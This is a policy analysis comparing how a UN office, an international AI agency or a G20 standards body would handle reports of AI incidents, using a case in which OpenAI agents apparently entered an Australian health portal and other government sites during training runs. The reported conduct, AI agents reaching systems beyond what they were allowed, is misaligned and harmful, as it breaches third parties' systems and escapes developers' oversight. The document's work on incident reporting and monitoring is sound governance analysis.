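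| | UN office | AI agency | G20 standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody, because the Assembly can only ask governments | OpenAI, under American law | OpenAI, if it has promised to or a national law requires it |
| Who learns, and when | Australia on 10 September, and the office whenever Australia chooses | The Australian and American contact offices and the agency, by 15 August | Australia by 15 August if OpenAI keeps its promise, and the body in a later summary |
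| What stays confidential | Whatever Australia leaves out | Technical details and trade secrets | The names of the company and the victim |
| How the Forum hears | From Australia or a UN document | From the agency, the same day | From the yearly review |
| Who can demand more | Nobody | The agency, from the American government | A national regulator, under its own law |
| Where the chain stops | A debate in the General Assembly | The agency's board, or a veto in the Security Council | A review sent to G20 ministers |
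| If Washington refuses to cooperate | Little changes | The agency shares what it already has | The United States sits out the review |
| If the affected state is not a member | A problem only for governments outside the UN | It gets a warning but cannot demand answers | It gets the developer's notice but has no seat at the review |

### Who hears first

The UN office would have saved the least time. A published list of contact points would not have made OpenAI write in August, but the company could have written to an office that answers at night, and Canberra would probably have avoided most of the nine days its officials took to tell the prime minister's office. Kwon said his colleagues saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

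The standards body does better than its weak legal position suggests. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". Such a company mainly needs a published rule on whom to tell, how soon, and how certain it must be first. OpenAI has since become much quicker to notify governments without any treaty, and it told the New South Wales government about another case within 48 hours.

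That improvement followed weeks of bad publicity and a summons from parliament, and less prominent developers may never face either. Some will also have reasons to delay. The Australian taskforce on the case is considering whether anyone committed an offence, and a company that fears prosecution may prefer to keep checking its facts. If the company missed the deadline, the standards body could do nothing until its next review, but the AI agency could immediately ask the American government for an explanation.

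Whether a report is on time depends on when the 72 hours begin. In September OpenAI announced a timetable for publishing incidents, with six business days for those "ready for disclosure" and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. A company that decides when an incident is ready can also decide when the deadline period starts. If the 72 hours ran from the end of the company's assessment, as the deadline in the health regulations does for governments, OpenAI could have argued on 9 September that it was still on time.

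None of the three designs shortens the 54 days before OpenAI found the access. Kwon said the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. A treaty or a standard could require such monitoring, but only an inspector or a national regulator could check that a developer does it.

### Secrecy on both sides

The Australian government wanted to control publicity too. The minister's staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask the company to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Officials had good reason to stay silent until they closed the portal on 15 September. They had less reason in the nine days before Albanese spoke publicly about the breach, though investigators were still checking other systems.

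Other governments had reason to want to hear sooner, because the same agents might have been inside their websites. The UN office could only have passed on what Australia sent it. The AI agency could have sent its members a summary in August without naming the weakness. The standards body would have removed the names of the company and the victim before publishing, which protects both but makes it hard for others to check their systems for the same agents.

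The smaller members of the Pacific Islands Forum would need to know whether their own websites had the same weakness. The Forum's secretariat in Suva mostly handles diplomacy, so any warning should also go to the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, which connects the region's government cyber security staff.

### Small incidents and the larger pattern

The Medicare case might not have qualified for a report. A briefing for the Australian minister called it "low impact", with no regulatory implications. A treaty that covered only serious damage would have excluded it.

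The Australian incident was one of many. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* reports that the agents had also entered sites belonging to the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Albanese did not know of the other cases when he announced the Australian one. Services Australia had seen one odd email, and only OpenAI could see how many incidents there were.

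An international body that received every minor report would have noticed that they came from one company's training runs. The AI agency would be entitled to these reports, while the UN office would get only those that governments chose to send. The drawback is paperwork, and most minor reports will lead to no action, so filing one should take the developer a few minutes on a standard form.

### If Washington refuses to cooperate

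The United States could plausibly refuse. Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN in the same week that more than 20 countries, including Australia, called for common standards. Washington had already criticised Australia for banning social media for children under 16, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

In the real case, though, Australia got what it needed from OpenAI, which offered a briefing and evidence and sent Kwon to Sydney. OpenAI and its rivals hope to expand in Australia, including with data centres, so its displeasure matters to them. Fiji or Samoa would have had far less influence over OpenAI and would need an international body more.

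Of the three designs, the AI agency loses most from a refusal because it relies most on the developer's home state. It could ask the American contact office for an explanation and get no answer. If it reported the matter to the Security Council, the United States would veto any action. If the United States had never joined, the 72-hour duty would not exist in American law. Australia would then depend on its own rules, and it does not expect to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation until 2027.

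The treaty can limit the damage by having the developer notify the affected government directly, so that the home state cannot hold the notice back. The United States could go further and forbid a company to discuss a model on national security grounds. Treaty wording would not help much in that case, and Australia would have only its own logs.

Under the standards-body design, the United States could withdraw from the review of its own company. As the G20's chair in 2026, it could also have left the reporting standard off the agenda. OpenAI's promise to follow the standard would still stand if both happened, which is an advantage of rules that companies adopt directly.

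### If the affected state is not a member

The UN office has the clearest advantage here, since every UN member takes part automatically. Taiwan is the important exception.

Suppose instead that Australia had stayed out of the AI agency while the United States had joined. Whether Australia had to be notified would depend on the treaty's wording. If American developers had to notify "affected governments", Australia would hear by 15 August, but if they had to notify only "affected members", it would hear nothing until OpenAI chose to write. The nuclear accident convention uses the wider rule and requires the IAEA to inform other states that may be affected, as well as its members and the relevant international organisations.

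Sending warnings to non-members costs the AI agency almost nothing and can help protect members, because an unrepaired system in one country can give an attacker a way into systems in neighbouring countries. Governments that pay for the agency might still object to outsiders getting its warnings free, so it could reserve expensive services, such as investigations and model tests, for members.

In the G20 version, the portal is in New Zealand, which is not a G20 member. A developer that followed the standard would notify New Zealand's government just as it would notify Australia's. If the developer did not follow the standard, New Zealand would have to ask a G20 member, most likely Australia, to raise the matter with the standards body.

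### Seven clauses

These clauses would suit the AI agency's treaty, and the first two would also work in the standard. The note after each clause gives its basis.

1. *Each member names one office that answers at any hour and can get information from every ministry. The body gives the list to developers.* Tested between governments, under the health regulations and the nuclear accident convention. Giving the list to companies is a proposal.
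2. *Developers notify every affected government and the body within 72 hours of first recording a suspected incident. The notice may be incomplete, but the developer must correct it.* Partly tested. EU data protection law sets the same limit and lets companies send details in stages, but they report to a European regulator. Notices to foreign governments are a proposal.
3. *The body may ask a member about an incident it learned of from any source, and the member replies within 24 hours.* Tested under the health regulations.
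4. *Developers keep the full record of an agent's run for two years. If an affected government asks, the body's evaluators examine the record on the developer's premises.* A proposal. The chemical weapons convention lets one member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no government has ever used that right.
5. *Within 14 days the body sends all members a factual summary without details that could help an attacker. Neither the developer nor a government can stop it.* Mostly a proposal. The WHO may share what it knows about an outbreak when a government refuses its help, but only if the risk is large enough to justify it.
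6. *The body warns any government at risk, whether or not it is a member, and the relevant regional organisation on the same day.* Tested under the nuclear accident convention, apart from the fixed deadline.
7. *The director notifies the Security Council and all UN members of any incident that meets agreed criteria, or of a series of smaller ones from the same developer. The board does not vote first.* Partly tested, through the IAEA's own duty to notify the Council. The criteria and the rule on series are proposals.

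Governments could adopt the second clause before agreeing on a treaty. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the October hearing that they would welcome it. If twenty countries each set their own form and deadline, a developer with a hundred victims would spend the first days working out which rules applied. A small standards body could easily write a common form. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents. Its experience would be useful, but governments should decide what counts as an incident and when the reporting period begins.
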